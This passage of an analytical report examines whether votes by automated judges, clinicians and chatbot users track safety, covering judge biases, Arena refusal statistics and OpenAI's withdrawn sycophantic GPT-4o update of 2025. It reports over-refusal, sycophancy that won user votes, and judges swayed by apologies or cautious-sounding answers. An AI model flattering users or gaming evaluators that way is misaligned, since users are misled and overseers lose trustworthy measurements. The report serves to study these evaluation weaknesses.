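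Hard cases may explain some of the disagreement, but not all of it. On child sexual abuse, which made up half the pairs, the human annotators agreed with each other 97% of the time, and the best judge agreed with them 78% of the time. On self-harm, no single judge exceeded 59%, although there were only 108 pairs. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, likewise found that judges recognize overt harm such as violence more reliably than bad advice on subjects such as finance. A judge's q therefore depends on the kind of harm, and it may be lowest for plausible but dangerous advice.

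Agreement with humans is also a poor measure of how easily a judge is fooled. Llama 3 70B agreed with the annotators most often but was strongly swayed by the apology, while Command R Plus agreed least often and was barely affected by it. If most of the safe answers in a test happen to contain apologies, a judge can score well just by preferring answers that apologize.

A panel of three judges with opposing biases was less sensitive to these features than most individual judges, but position and apologies still affected its verdicts. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant suggest asking a narrower question instead, such as whether an answer contains misinformation. The apology effect can also affect some judges that grade answers one at a time. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) found that a brief refusal before harmful text barely affected most of these judges but misled one about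 a fifth of the time.

### Why the studies disagree about length

AlpacaEval's judge seemed to favor long answers, yet added length changed no safety judge's results by more than 2.5 points. The most likely reason is that the two studies tested length differently. Dubois and colleagues asked models for more detail, and a model following that instruction may improve its answer by adding examples, explanations and caveats. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant had a model reword each answer at greater length without adding information.

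The 63% penalty for short answers in *Style Outweighs Substance* has the same problem. The rewriting model had instructions to remove helpful tips and comments in code, so the judge may have been penalizing the loss of useful material.

Differences in content can't fully explain the results, because the studies also used different judges and asked different questions. Lukassen and colleagues help separate these causes because they asked about general quality and used padding meant to add no information. GPT-3.5 Turbo still favored the padded answers, so at least one older judge favored length for its own sake. Five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, penalized the padding. All five penalized good answers often enough to count as biased, which the researchers defined as at least five wrong reactions per 100 prompts beyond chance.

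Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, studied 21 judges released up to April 2026 and found almost no correlation between length and verdict (below 0.011). They didn't edit any answers, so a preference for useful detail and a penalty for padding could have canceled out. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that length bias differs between model families, so a correction designed for one judge may not suit another.

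If a judge now rewards only useful detail, a length correction can distort win rates. The regression treats the entire advantage of longer answers as bias, including the part that comes from a good explanation or a necessary warning.

### What still sways judges in 2026

Position bias has become much smaller in the leading judges. In tests by Lukassen and colleagues, swapping the answers changed at most 6% of the 2026 judges' verdicts beyond chance, compared with 37% and 21% for two judges from 2024. But Norman and colleagues found that two widely used judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B, still favored one position, giving it about 63% and 69% of the wins instead of 50%. Both gave highly consistent verdicts when asked again, so repeating a test would not have exposed the bias.

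Lukassen and colleagues tested judges on answers that a model had rewritten to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful, and the newest judges reacted at least as strongly as the older ones. The emotional rewrites may also have made the answers less clear, but the result fits the heavy penalty for sarcasm that Feuer and colleagues found. *Judging the Judges* found style bias ranging from 0.10 to 0.76 across judges, and *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested 12 biases and concluded that even strong judges remain susceptible to several.

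Citations also affect verdicts, usually unfavorably. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that a fake source lowered a model's win rate by up to eight points, and the 2026 judges still marked down good answers with invented citations. Penalizing an invented source is reasonable, but the model also lost about half its score when Feuer and colleagues added real references on the general subject of each question. This was partly because GPT-4o mini judged the references unnecessary. A model version that starts citing medical guidelines could lose votes for the same reason.

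Cheaper judges may bring back old biases. Lukassen and colleagues mainly studied typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. The typical 2026 language-model judge costs 37 times as much to run as these models. The order of the answers biased all eight decision models, and giving the better answer an emotional tone cut the typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. Two of the eight were built on Qwen3.8-27B, and a claim that most people preferred the other answer swayed them far more than it swayed Qwen3.8-27B itself.

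These 2026 experiments measure general quality, so they provide no new estimate of q. But they show that judges can lose one bias and keep another, which is a reason to test for each separately.

### Comparing answers or grading them one at a time

The format of the question can also make a judge more superficial. In *The Comparative Trap*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2025) had the same judges choose between two answers side by side and, separately, score each answer on its own. They used 1,131 ordinary comparisons and 319 misleading ones, in which one answer followed the user's instruction and the other looked polished but didn't follow it. The table shows the share of verdicts that matched human verdicts.

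| Judge | Misleading pairs, graded singly | Misleading pairs, side by side | Ordinary pairs, graded singly | Ordinary pairs, side by side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52% | 36% | 52% | 61% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78% | 68% | 62% | 67% |
| GPT-4 | 83% | 78% | 55% | 68% |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 86% | 52% | 69% |

Side-by-side comparison worked better on ordinary pairs, which helps explain its popularity. On the misleading pairs, it made every judge less accurate, and GPT-3.5 Turbo chose the flawed answer nearly two thirds of the time. If the flaw had been dangerous, that rate would correspond to a q of 0.36, and a model that made the mistake more often would have won more votes.

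Jeong and colleagues read the explanations behind 100 of the automated judges' wrong verdicts and found that 64 correctly described the weakness of the answer the judge chose. Asking for an explanation therefore doesn't guarantee that the verdict will follow from it. On the misleading pairs, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 86% to 83% when it had to explain its reasoning first.

A better approach was to have the judge comment on each answer separately, then use both comments to choose between them. This raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy on the misleading pairs from 36% to 54%, but GPT-4o's hardly changed. The disadvantage of side-by-side comparison was already small for GPT-4o, the strongest judge in the study, and may be even smaller for current judges. The flaws were failures to follow instructions, and a judge that spots those may still miss a lethal dose if it doesn't know which doses are lethal.

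## Studies that check preference rankings against an independent standard

To check whether votes favor better answers, researchers need a separate way to judge the answers. Two 2026 studies used such a standard and reached opposite conclusions. Remeli and Hardt (2026) used questions with known answers and found that pairwise votes put models in nearly the right order. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) used clinicians' ratings of harm and concluded that preference is a poor guide to clinical safety.

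### Ranking models by how often they are right

Remeli and Hardt took five well-known benchmarks and removed the options from the multiple-choice questions, so models had to write out their answers. A judge then chose the better answer in each pair without seeing the correct answer. Their main judge was gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI. They ranked the models by Bradley–Terry scores fitted to the judge's choices and compared this ranking with the ranking by accuracy.

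The table shows the agreement as Kendall's tau (τ), which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The share of model pairs in the wrong order is (1 − τ)/2.

| Benchmark | Models ranked | τ, gpt-oss-20b | τ, o3 | τ, phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions in many subjects) | 12 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level problems) | 10 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.51 |
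| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 27 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.59 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) | 13 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 11 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.16 |

With gpt-oss-20b as the judge, only 6% to 9% of model pairs were in the wrong order on four of the five benchmarks. Spearman's rank correlation was above 0.9 on those four.

SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts, was the exception. As a judge, gpt-oss-20b put about a fifth of the model pairs in the wrong order, and it gets only 4.9% of the SimpleQA questions right itself. Microsoft's phi-4, which gets 4.5% right, misordered 42% of the pairs, not much better than chance. OpenAI's o3, which gets 59.3% right, was a much better judge. SimpleQA is probably the closest of the five benchmarks to the medical examples in earlier sections, because a maximum safe dose is also a fact that a judge either knows or doesn't.

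Most of the weak judges still ranked models better by comparing answers than by marking each one right or wrong. When gpt-oss-20b marked SimpleQA answers one at a time, its τ fell to 0.24, and phi-4's fell to −0.48. Phi-4 had marked most "I don't know" answers as wrong, which penalized models for abstaining. Google's Gemma 3 27B did better marking single answers (τ = 0.67) than comparing them (0.24). It marked 91% of the attempted answers correct, but those it marked wrong came mostly from the worst models.

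Remeli and Hardt dropped every SimpleQA comparison in which a model declined to answer, and Claude models declined 36% to 62% of the questions. Their ranking therefore doesn't show whether a judge prefers an honest "I don't know" to a confident mistake, a choice that matters for safety.

### Why style did so little damage

In about 58% of the comparisons, both answers were right or both were wrong, so the judge had to choose on some basis other than correctness. Correcting for length, formatting and the judge's preference for its own model family barely changed the ranking. When Remeli and Hardt used only the pairs with equally correct answers, τ still averaged 0.68, compared with 0.80 for all pairs.

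Part of the explanation is a fault called echo, in which a model gives its final answer and then keeps repeating itself. In a test on answers that had no repetition, with o3 as the judge, adding repetition to the first answer cut its chance of winning from 65% to 29%, and adding it to the second answer raised the first answer's chance to 81%. Repetition had no clear effect on pairs where exactly one answer was correct, although that test had only 108 pairs.

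Models that echo also tend to be wrong more often. On BIG-Bench Hard, GPT-4o never echoed, while Qwen3-0.6B did so in 98% of its answers. A judge that only penalized repetition would therefore favor the more accurate model even when both answers were correct. Repetition can separate models this way when they range from very weak to very strong. It is less useful for comparing two successive versions of a commercial chatbot, which probably both stop when they have finished. It also might not reveal a safety regression, because an answer that recommends a fatal dose can be as free of repetition as one that doesn't.

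### Models less than one point apart

Before ranking the models, Remeli and Hardt removed 13% to 29% of them, depending on the benchmark, so that every remaining pair differed by at least one percentage point in accuracy. This makes sense if the aim is to avoid scoring a judge on differences that may be noise. But in the running example the harm rate rises from 0.1% to 0.2%, and that increase is a tenth of the smallest gap they allowed.

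They checked whether the filter had inflated their results. Removing it on GSM8K raised the number of models from 27 to 41 and lowered τ only from 0.85 to 0.82. This suggests that the ranking as a whole holds up without the filter, but it is little evidence about the closest pairs, because most of the 820 possible pairs among 41 models are still far apart.

Brocai and Becker explain why such a figure can hide poor judgment on close pairs. In a Bradley–Terry fit, reversing one verdict changes the log-likelihood (the measure of how well the scores fit the votes) by exactly the gap in strength between the two items, so a wrong verdict on a close pair barely affects the fit. They simulated judges that all agreed with people on 60% of comparisons and differed only in where their mistakes fell. The judges whose mistakes fell on distant pairs produced much worse rankings. In their experiments with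 real judges, consistency on the most distant quarter of pairs had a correlation of 0.90 with ranking accuracy, compared with 0.25 for the closest quarter.

A perfect judge needs about 78,000 direct comparisons to reliably detect a one-percentage-point difference in accuracy between two otherwise equal models. On GSM8K, each pair of models was compared about 285 times on average. Pooling votes across all the models helps, but the study was not designed to detect differences this small.

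Errors were also common. Exactly one answer was correct in 26% to 37% of pairs, depending on the benchmark. In the running example, exactly one answer is harmful in only about 0.3% of pairs.

Remeli and Hardt restrict their claim to tasks with known answers and warn that a relative ranking can't reveal that every model is bad at a task. In their conference slides, they likewise say that preferences can reflect performance in "this verifiable setting".

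### Clinicians' votes and clinicians' safety ratings

Elhassan and colleagues had a separate judgment of harm, which the benchmark study lacked. Their data come from MOOVE, a platform where clinicians see two answers to a medical question, without the models' names, and choose the better one. The clinicians also rate the answers from −2 to +2 on several criteria, including harmlessness and accuracy. A rating of −1 or −2 counts as a failure, meaning the answer could mislead or endanger a patient. The data include 26,804 votes from at least 736 clinicians in more than 28 countries. The team had reached the same conclusion in a workshop version, *I Can't Believe It's Not Safer*, which used 18,685 votes.

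The study covers 13 models, of which the results list 12. The failure rates are shares of ratings.

| Preference rank | Model | Bradley–Terry score | Harmlessness failures | Accuracy failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-OSS 120B | 0.82 | 18.0% | 18.4% |
| 2 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.73 | 7.2% | 5.1% |
| 3 | DeepSeek-Chat | 0.41 | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| 4 | GPT-5 | 0.33 | 14.5% | 12.3% |
| 5 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.23 | 14.9% | 26.3% |
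| 6 | Pixtral Large | 0.15 | 15.7% | 30.9% |
| 7 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.02 | 15.6% | 37.5% |
| 8 | MedGemma 27B | 0.01 | 9.2% | 6.3% |
| 9 | Qwen-VL Max | −0.08 | 17.7% | 42.0% |
| 10 | Llama 3.3 70B Meditron | −0.25 | 14.8% | 0.0% |
| 11 | Llama 3.3 70B | −0.53 | 6.8% | 0.0% |
| 12 | GPT-4o | −0.70 | 15.7% | 35.4% |

The model clinicians preferred most also has the highest rate of harmlessness failures in the table, at 18.0%. Elhassan and colleagues contrast this with 7.2% for what they call a more conservative model. The two models' Bradley–Terry scores differ by 0.09, which means the favorite should win about 52% of the time. On paper, this looks like the example that opened the report, in which a model narrowly wins the vote while failing more than twice as often.

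### Harm concentrated in particular specialties

Specialties differed much more than the averages over all of medicine show. The next table lists the study's three riskiest and three safest specialties.

| Specialty | Either kind of failure | Accuracy failures | Harmlessness failures | Answers rated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiology (ECG) | 89.9% | 86.9% | 24.4% | 1,226 |
| Pathology | 38.2% | 36.2% | 31.2% | 1,360 |
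| Diagnostics | 34.6% | 32.7% | 25.0% | 52 |
| Reproductive health | 3.6% | 2.9% | 1.4% | 2,084 |
| Endocrinology | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 218 |
| General surgery | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 41 |

In the ECG cases, models had to read images of the heart's electrical activity, and most of their readings were wrong. If two models each fail on accuracy 87% of the time, independently of each other, then in about three quarters of their comparisons one model will win the vote even though both are wrong.

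Some of the differences reflect how hard the questions were. In infectious diseases, the average harmlessness score was 1.58 on prompts of up to 57 words and −0.19 on prompts of more than 114 words. The models were no more cautious with longer cases, refusing about 1.5% of the time regardless of length. The zero failure rate in general surgery is weak evidence of safety, since a model that fails 5% of the time would have about a one in eight chance of giving 41 answers without a failure.

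### Does the preference leader really do more harm?

The comparison between 18.0% and 7.2% is weaker than it looks. The "more conservative" model is Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the clinicians ranked second, and the margins of error of the two models' preference scores overlap. The third-ranked model has the lowest harmlessness failure rate, so two of the three most preferred models were among the safer ones.

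The paper also prints a Spearman correlation of −0.64 between preference and harmlessness failures, and that figure doesn't follow from its own results. Rank the 12 models from most to least preferred and from fewest to most failures, and let d be the difference between a model's two ranks. The squared differences add up to 267.5, so the correlation is

1 − 6 × 267.5/(12 × (12² − 1)) ≈ 0.06.

A value of 1 would mean that the more preferred model always fails less often, and 0 would mean no relationship. The value for accuracy failures is 0.08. The sign of the printed figure is ambiguous. The figure supports the paper's argument if it relates failures to rank numbers, where 1 is the most preferred model, but contradicts the argument if it relates failures to preference scores.

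Removing just one model, GPT-OSS 120B, raises the recalculated correlation from 0.06 to 0.38. With only 12 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.6. So the table provides no evidence that preference tracks safety across these models, but it doesn't show that clinicians prefer dangerous ones either.

A more basic problem is that the models faced different cases. Elhassan and colleagues acknowledge this and warn against using the table to compare models. Each specialty chose models relevant to its own work, and models that can read images got more of the difficult image cases. This difference alone could produce the whole gap. For example, two equally safe models might both fail 31.2% of pathology cases and 1.4% of reproductive health cases, the averages above. If pathology made up 56% of the first model's cases and 19% of the second's, with the rest from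 reproductive health, their overall failure rates would be about 18% and 7%.

Case difficulty affects preference scores less than failure rates, because each vote compares two answers to the same question. Harder cases raise a model's failure rate but don't necessarily reduce its share of votes, so the two measures can diverge even if every clinician votes for the safer answer.

The overall level of harm is also uncertain. Elhassan and colleagues reported harmlessness failure rates of 22% for short prompts and 37% for long ones. Both are higher than the rate for any model in their table, so the table and the breakdown by prompt length can't be measuring the same thing on the same answers.

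### How often clinicians choose the safer answer

Another part of the study avoids the problem of unequal cases. For 5,168 comparisons, the clinician who voted had also rated both answers, so it's possible to see whether clinicians voted for the answer they had rated safer.

| Criterion | Chosen answer rated better | Rated equal | Chosen answer rated worse | Better, as a share of votes with a difference |
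|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% | 93% |
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% | 97% |
| Clinical reasoning | 58.5% | 39.1% | 2.4% | 96% |
| Handling of uncertainty | 54.7% | 41.3% | 4.0% | 93% |

When clinicians in Elhassan and colleagues' study recorded a difference in harmlessness between two answers, they chose the safer one 54 times out of 58 (93%). This is the best evidence in the paper, and it is evidence against the claim in the paper's title. Elhassan and colleagues emphasize that in 46% of votes the chosen answer was no safer than the other, but almost all of those were ties on harmlessness, which can't show whether a voter cares about safety.

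It also gives an estimate of 0.93 for expert judges' harm sensitivity, q. This is far above the 62% to 71% agreement with people that automated judges reached when asked which of two answers was safer. The true figure is probably lower, because the same clinician gave both the vote and the harmlessness ratings. A clinician who liked an answer may have rated it as safer for that reason, or adjusted the ratings to fit the vote. Clinicians agreed only moderately with each other about harmlessness, so one clinician's vote would match a colleague's ratings less often than their own. The estimate also includes every difference on the scale, such as +2 against +1, whereas q concerns pairs in which exactly one answer is harmful. Clinicians might be better at rejecting plainly dangerous answers than at separating good ones from very good ones.

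Even with a q of 0.93, the developer in the running example would need about 10.6 million comparisons to detect the regression, according to the formula for rare harm. That is more than 14,000 for each of the 736 clinicians. If all 26,804 votes in the study had compared the same two versions, they would have been enough to reliably detect a change in the harm rate of about two percentage points or more.

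Good judges can also prefer a more harmful model overall if it has other strengths. If the failure rates of 18.0% and 7.2% came from the same cases and q were 0.93, GPT-OSS 120B, the more harmful model, could still beat Gemini 2.5 Flash by 52% to 48%. It would need to win about 59% of the comparisons in which both answers were harmful or neither was.

### What else influenced the votes

Elhassan and colleagues also tried to predict each vote from three groups of features. They scored the predictions with a pseudo-R², which is 0 when predictions are no better than guessing and 1 when they are perfect.

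| Features | Pseudo-R² | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Safety: accuracy and harmlessness ratings | 0.551 | 48.3% |
| Surface: length, clarity and completeness | 0.588 | 51.6% |
| Behavior: refusing, or referring the patient elsewhere | 0.0002 | 0.1% |
| All features together | 0.731 | |

The study concludes that surface features explain slightly more of the clinicians' preferences than safety does. However, the surface features and safety ratings overlap heavily in what they explain. Adding the safety ratings to the surface features improves the fit by only 0.143, and adding the surface features to the safety ratings improves it by 0.180. Either set could account for the remaining 0.41 or so, so the share attributed to surface features doesn't mean that clinicians decided half their votes on style.

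A clinician who votes for the more complete answer may be voting for the safer one, because completeness isn't really a surface feature in medicine. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) asked specialists to rate 4,249 possible actions in 100 real cases, then checked which of those actions 31 models recommended. Omissions, such as failing to order a critical test, made up 76.6% of the severely harmful errors.

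As a remedy, Elhassan and colleagues calculated a safety-adjusted ranking. They reversed each vote in which the clinician had rated the losing answer as more harmless or more accurate, then refitted the Bradley–Terry scores. Several of the more cautious models moved up, and some persuasive but weaker ones moved down. This correction takes little extra work for anyone who already collects both votes and ratings. Clinicians contradicted their own harmlessness ratings in 4.0% of votes and their accuracy ratings in 2.1%, so the rule reverses only between 4% and about 6% of the votes that have ratings.

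The adjusted ranking is still made of votes, so it doesn't account for severity. The rule can even reverse a vote for the less harmful answer if the other answer was slightly more accurate. A safety team would learn more by reading the failure rates directly from the ratings.

### When every model gets the same cases

Wu and colleagues compared models more fairly, because all 31 faced the same cases. They weighted each error by its severity to produce a safety score, then compared the scores with the models' Arena ratings. The correlation was 0.64, so Arena ratings account for about 41% of the variation in safety scores. GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, correlated almost as strongly with the safety scores, at 0.61. Public votes probably predict clinical safety here because more capable models tend to win votes and also make fewer medical mistakes.

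Severe errors were common in this study too. The best models made about 12 to 15 per 100 cases and the worst about 40. With differences that large, a measure of general ability would likely have some relationship with safety. Even with this correlation, a popular model could easily be less safe than a less popular one.

Omissions are also hard for voters to detect. A recommendation only to reassure the patient contains no dangerous instruction, but it would have caused 29 severe errors across the 100 cases. A voter may notice that one answer lacks a necessary test if the other mentions it. If both leave it out, only a voter who already knows the test is necessary will see the problem.

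### Judges without medical training

Most people who vote on chatbots' medical advice aren't clinicians. In *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict*, Raghunath, Thies and Jain (2026) showed 100 adults in Bangalore pairs of nearly identical conversations about a cold, a toddler's diarrhea and a headache. One chatbot ended by recommending treatment that followed medical guidelines. The other recommended unnecessary antibiotics for the cold, an antidiarrheal drug unsuitable for children under two, and an injection for the headache.

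When asked whose advice they would accept, 54% of participants chose the overprescribing chatbot in at least two of the three cases. The guideline answer received about 45% of all choices, which gives an estimate for q of 0.45, although the sample is too small to distinguish this from an even split. If q were 0.45, a version that overprescribed more often would gain votes. Among participants with a degree, 64% mostly preferred the guideline chatbot, compared with 28% of those who had left education by the end of school. Some participants did not see advice to rest as treatment.

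Raghunath and colleagues then had 100 other people compare the same overprescribing chatbot with one that gave the guideline advice and a brief explanation, for example that antibiotics treat bacterial infections and not colds. This time, participants chose the guideline answer about 75% of the time. The medical advice was the same, so q depends on both who is voting and whether the answer gives them a reason to reject the alternative. The participants all came from one campus, and the researchers chose the cases because common practice in India departs from the guidelines, so neither figure is a general estimate for lay voters.

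Smaller mistakes are also easy to miss. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) describes a fact-check of 50 conversations, in which 9 of the 12 answers that made factual claims contained an error. Most of the errors were plausible, such as a number that was slightly off. In two cases, the user chose the answer with the most mistakes. Another user, an expert on Italian comics, pressed the model until it made something up, and noticed that it had.

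### Why both results can hold

The benchmark and clinical results are consistent with each other when we account for which faults the judges could recognize and how often those faults occurred. Gpt-oss-20b could recognize many wrong answers in school mathematics, and the models gave a lot of them, so its votes produced a good ranking. It lacked most of the facts that SimpleQA tests, and its ranking there was much worse. The clinicians could usually recognize an answer they considered less safe and vote against it, but many pairs showed no difference in safety, so other qualities decided those votes.

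A competent judge would probably notice a large, obvious decline and vote against a new version that got 10% more of its mathematics wrong or often recommended the wrong treatment to clinicians. But neither team compared successive versions of a model that differed in a rare harm. Remeli and Hardt excluded models with nearly equal accuracy, and Elhassan and colleagues compared models from different families with failure rates of 5% to 18%. Even the lowest of those rates is 25 times that of the more dangerous version in the running example.

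## Votes of real users: refusals in Chatbot Arena and the GPT-4o update of 2025

Clinicians rate medical answers as professionals, whereas ordinary users usually want what they asked for, even when refusing is the safest response. Users may also enjoy an answer that is bad for them. Votes and ratings from deployed chatbots provide evidence about both situations.

### How users vote on refusals

Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, studied 49,938 Arena comparisons, each with a single prompt and one answer from each model. Pasch labeled 3,500 answers by hand and trained a classifier to label the rest. The classifier agreed with the hand labels on 88% of the answers held back for testing.

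In an ethical refusal, the model declines a request on legal, moral or safety grounds. In a technical refusal, it cites one of its limits, such as having no access to today's gold price. In a disclaimer, it mentions one of these reservations but still attempts the task. In the last column of the table, a tie counts as half a win.

| Kind of answer | Share of answers | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate |
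|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.2% | 36% | 33% | 31% | 51.5% |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1.2% | 38% | 34% | 28% | 52% |
| Technical disclaimer | 5.7% | 30% | 39% | 31% | 45.5% |
| Technical refusal | 3.2% | 16% | 46% | 39% | 35.5% |
| Ethical refusal | 2.7% | 8% | 51% | 41% | 28.5% |

Ethical refusals won outright only 8% of the time, and 4% when the other model gave an ordinary answer. Technical refusals also didn't give users what they had asked for, but they won twice as often. Pasch suggests that people find ethical refusals moralizing, but this is a guess because the votes don't include reasons.

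Warnings also seem to lose votes, so a new version of a model could gain votes by dropping them. In a regression that controlled for the two models, the type of answer the opponent gave and the length of both answers, an ethical disclaimer lowered the chance of winning by 7 percentage points and raised the chance of losing by 11. Ethical disclaimers look as popular as ordinary answers in the table, but they were often compared with outright refusals.

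### Which refusals users accept

Pasch ran the refused requests through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flags subjects such as violence, hate and illegal activity. Users tolerated refusals more when the tool had flagged the request.

| Refused request | Refusals | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not flagged | 1,859 | 7% | 55% | 38% | 26% |
| Flagged for any reason | 796 | 11% | 43% | 45% | 33.5% |
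| Flagged as illegal activity | 443 | 15% | 34% | 51% | 40.5% |
| Flagged as hate | 41 | 17% | 44% | 39% | 36.5% |
| Flagged as violence | 234 | 5% | 57% | 38% | 24% |

Refusals did best on requests about illegal activity, but even there they lost more than twice as often as they won. Many of the ties probably come from pairs in which both models refused, so the win rate against a model that complied would be lower than 40.5%. The figures for single categories are less certain. The hate figure is based on 41 refusals, and Pasch reports identical rates for violence and sexual content, which may be a copying error.

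Among ethical refusals, an increase of one standard deviation in length also went with a rise of 9 percentage points in outright wins. Refusals that stayed closer to the subject of the request did slightly better too. Pasch concludes that models should explain themselves and offer alternatives instead of using a stock phrase. That may be good advice, but length went with almost the same rise, about 8 points, across answers of every kind, so users may simply have been rewarding longer answers, as some automated judges do.

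### What a model gains by refusing less

Suppose an average model in this data stopped making ethical refusals, and its new answers did as well as ordinary ones. Its win rate would rise by

2.66% × (51.5% − 28.5%) ≈ 0.6 percentage points,

or about four Elo points. A model that had refused 10% of requests would gain 2.3 percentage points, or 16 Elo points. A developer would need about 52,000 comparisons to detect the average model's gain reliably, so a test with Arena's usual minimum of 1,000 votes would miss it, but it could still change the order of closely matched models on a leaderboard.

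About three quarters of the gain comes from requests that the moderation tool didn't flag. These made up 70% of the refused requests and included lighthearted jokes and cheating in video games. Many were probably false refusals, and a developer who removed them would deserve the extra votes.

The requests about illegal activity are more worrying. Refusals of these made up 0.44% of all answers. If the model complied with every one of them, and each new answer was harmful, its harm rate would rise by 0.44 percentage points. A perfect judge would lower its win rate by 0.22 points. With these users, the same calculation as before gives

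0.44% × (51.5% − 40.5%) ≈ 0.05 percentage points,

and this time it is a gain. The voters as a group act like a judge with a harm sensitivity, q, of about 0.39, which is below one half. The effect is tiny, about a third of an Elo point, but it points the wrong way. A developer who looked only at the win rate couldn't tell whether the new version had started telling jokes or explaining how to commit fraud.

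These estimates depend on averages that might not hold. A model that answers a sensitive request will often face one that refuses it, and would then win more than 51.5% of the time. In Pasch's regression, which accounts for the opponent's behavior, the penalty for an ethical refusal is about 35 points instead of 23. With that penalty, the average model would gain 0.9 points of win rate, or about six Elo points.

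However, the votes cover models from 2024 or earlier, and some recent models refuse far fewer harmless requests. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, has few false refusals left to remove.

The link between refusals and lost votes may also not be causal. Pasch did not assign refusals at random, and people who ask about illegal activity may vote differently from other users. Some may have been testing whether they could get a model to misbehave, so a refusal was bound to disappoint them. Arena's visitors choose to take part and may not resemble the users of a particular product.

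Refusals can also change which requests people make. In *User preferences for large language model refusals*, Kireyev and Vitorino (2025) used Arena data to estimate a discrete choice model of whether users make a safe or a risky request and which answer they choose when either language model might refuse. They found that proprietary models gave better answers and had larger market shares but refused more often than open-source models, which allowed weaker open-source models to compete for risky requests. They estimate that the market could become more concentrated in favor of proprietary models if every model had to follow the same moderation policy.

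A model can therefore win votes on risky requests because its rivals refuse, even if its answers are worse. If users learn that it complies and send more of these requests, its harm rate across all traffic will rise even though its response to each request hasn't changed.

### Automated judges are kinder to refusals

A developer might hope that an automated judge would value refusals properly even if users dislike them. Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, had GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B judge the same comparisons. The last column below repeats the earlier calculation for each judge, showing how much an average model would gain by giving up ethical refusals.

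| Judge | Wins for ethical refusals | Losses | Ties | Win rate | Gain from never refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena users | 8% | 51% | 41% | 28.5% | 0.6 points |
| GPT-4o | 31% | 50% | 19% | 40.5% | 0.3 points |
| Llama 3 70B | 27% | 58% | 15% | 34.5% | 0.5 points |

GPT-4o gave ethical refusals almost four times as many wins as people did, because it often chose the refusal where people had declared a tie. It voted against these refusals about as often as people did (50% of the time, compared with 51%), while Llama 3 70B voted against them more often. Ordinary answers still had a higher win rate than refusals with either model as the judge, so a model could gain by refusing less.

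People penalized ethical refusals more heavily than technical ones, while both automated judges did the opposite. Pasch calls this a moderation bias and suggests that training led the judges to rate ethical refusals as good behavior, but did not test that explanation.

A judge that favors refusals isn't necessarily good at detecting harm. Most of the refused requests were unflagged, so some of GPT-4o's extra votes may have gone to models that refused harmless requests, such as a request for a joke. A developer who relies on such a judge may reward responses for merely sounding cautious, like the apologies that swayed the judges Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested.

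### The GPT-4o update

Refusals lose votes because users don't get what they want. Sycophancy, which is excessive flattery or agreement, can also win votes because users like hearing it. In April 2025, OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o after an A/B test on real users had favored it.

The update to GPT-4o combined several changes, including better use of feedback, improvements to the chatbot's memory and more recent data. According to OpenAI, each had looked beneficial on its own. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the score used in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model writes answers and the company adjusts it to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main part of the score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

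OpenAI used user approval both to train the model and to test it. A model trained to earn thumbs-ups will tend to do well in a test that counts them, so the A/B test was a poor check on this change.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes the decision in more detail. The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the article. Engineers made many candidate versions, kept the handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety, and gave those to some users. Four employees said users preferred the answers of one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it every day.

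The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone also tried HH and thought it prolonged conversations too much and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, so the team had only this impression to weigh against the favorable numbers. OpenAI released the update anyway and later called the decision "the wrong call".

The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its testers hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If the employees are right, some staff had identified the problem before release and the company gave more weight to the user data.

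OpenAI began releasing the update on April 24 and finished the next day. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. When one jokingly asked whether a café serving soggy cereal was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. On the night of April 27, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage, and on April 28 it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

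### What the user test measured

OpenAI didn't publish the win rates from its A/B test, so outsiders can't tell how large HH's lead was or how much of it came from flattery. HH may also have been better in other ways. But both accounts make clear that users favored a version that the company withdrew within days because of its behavior.

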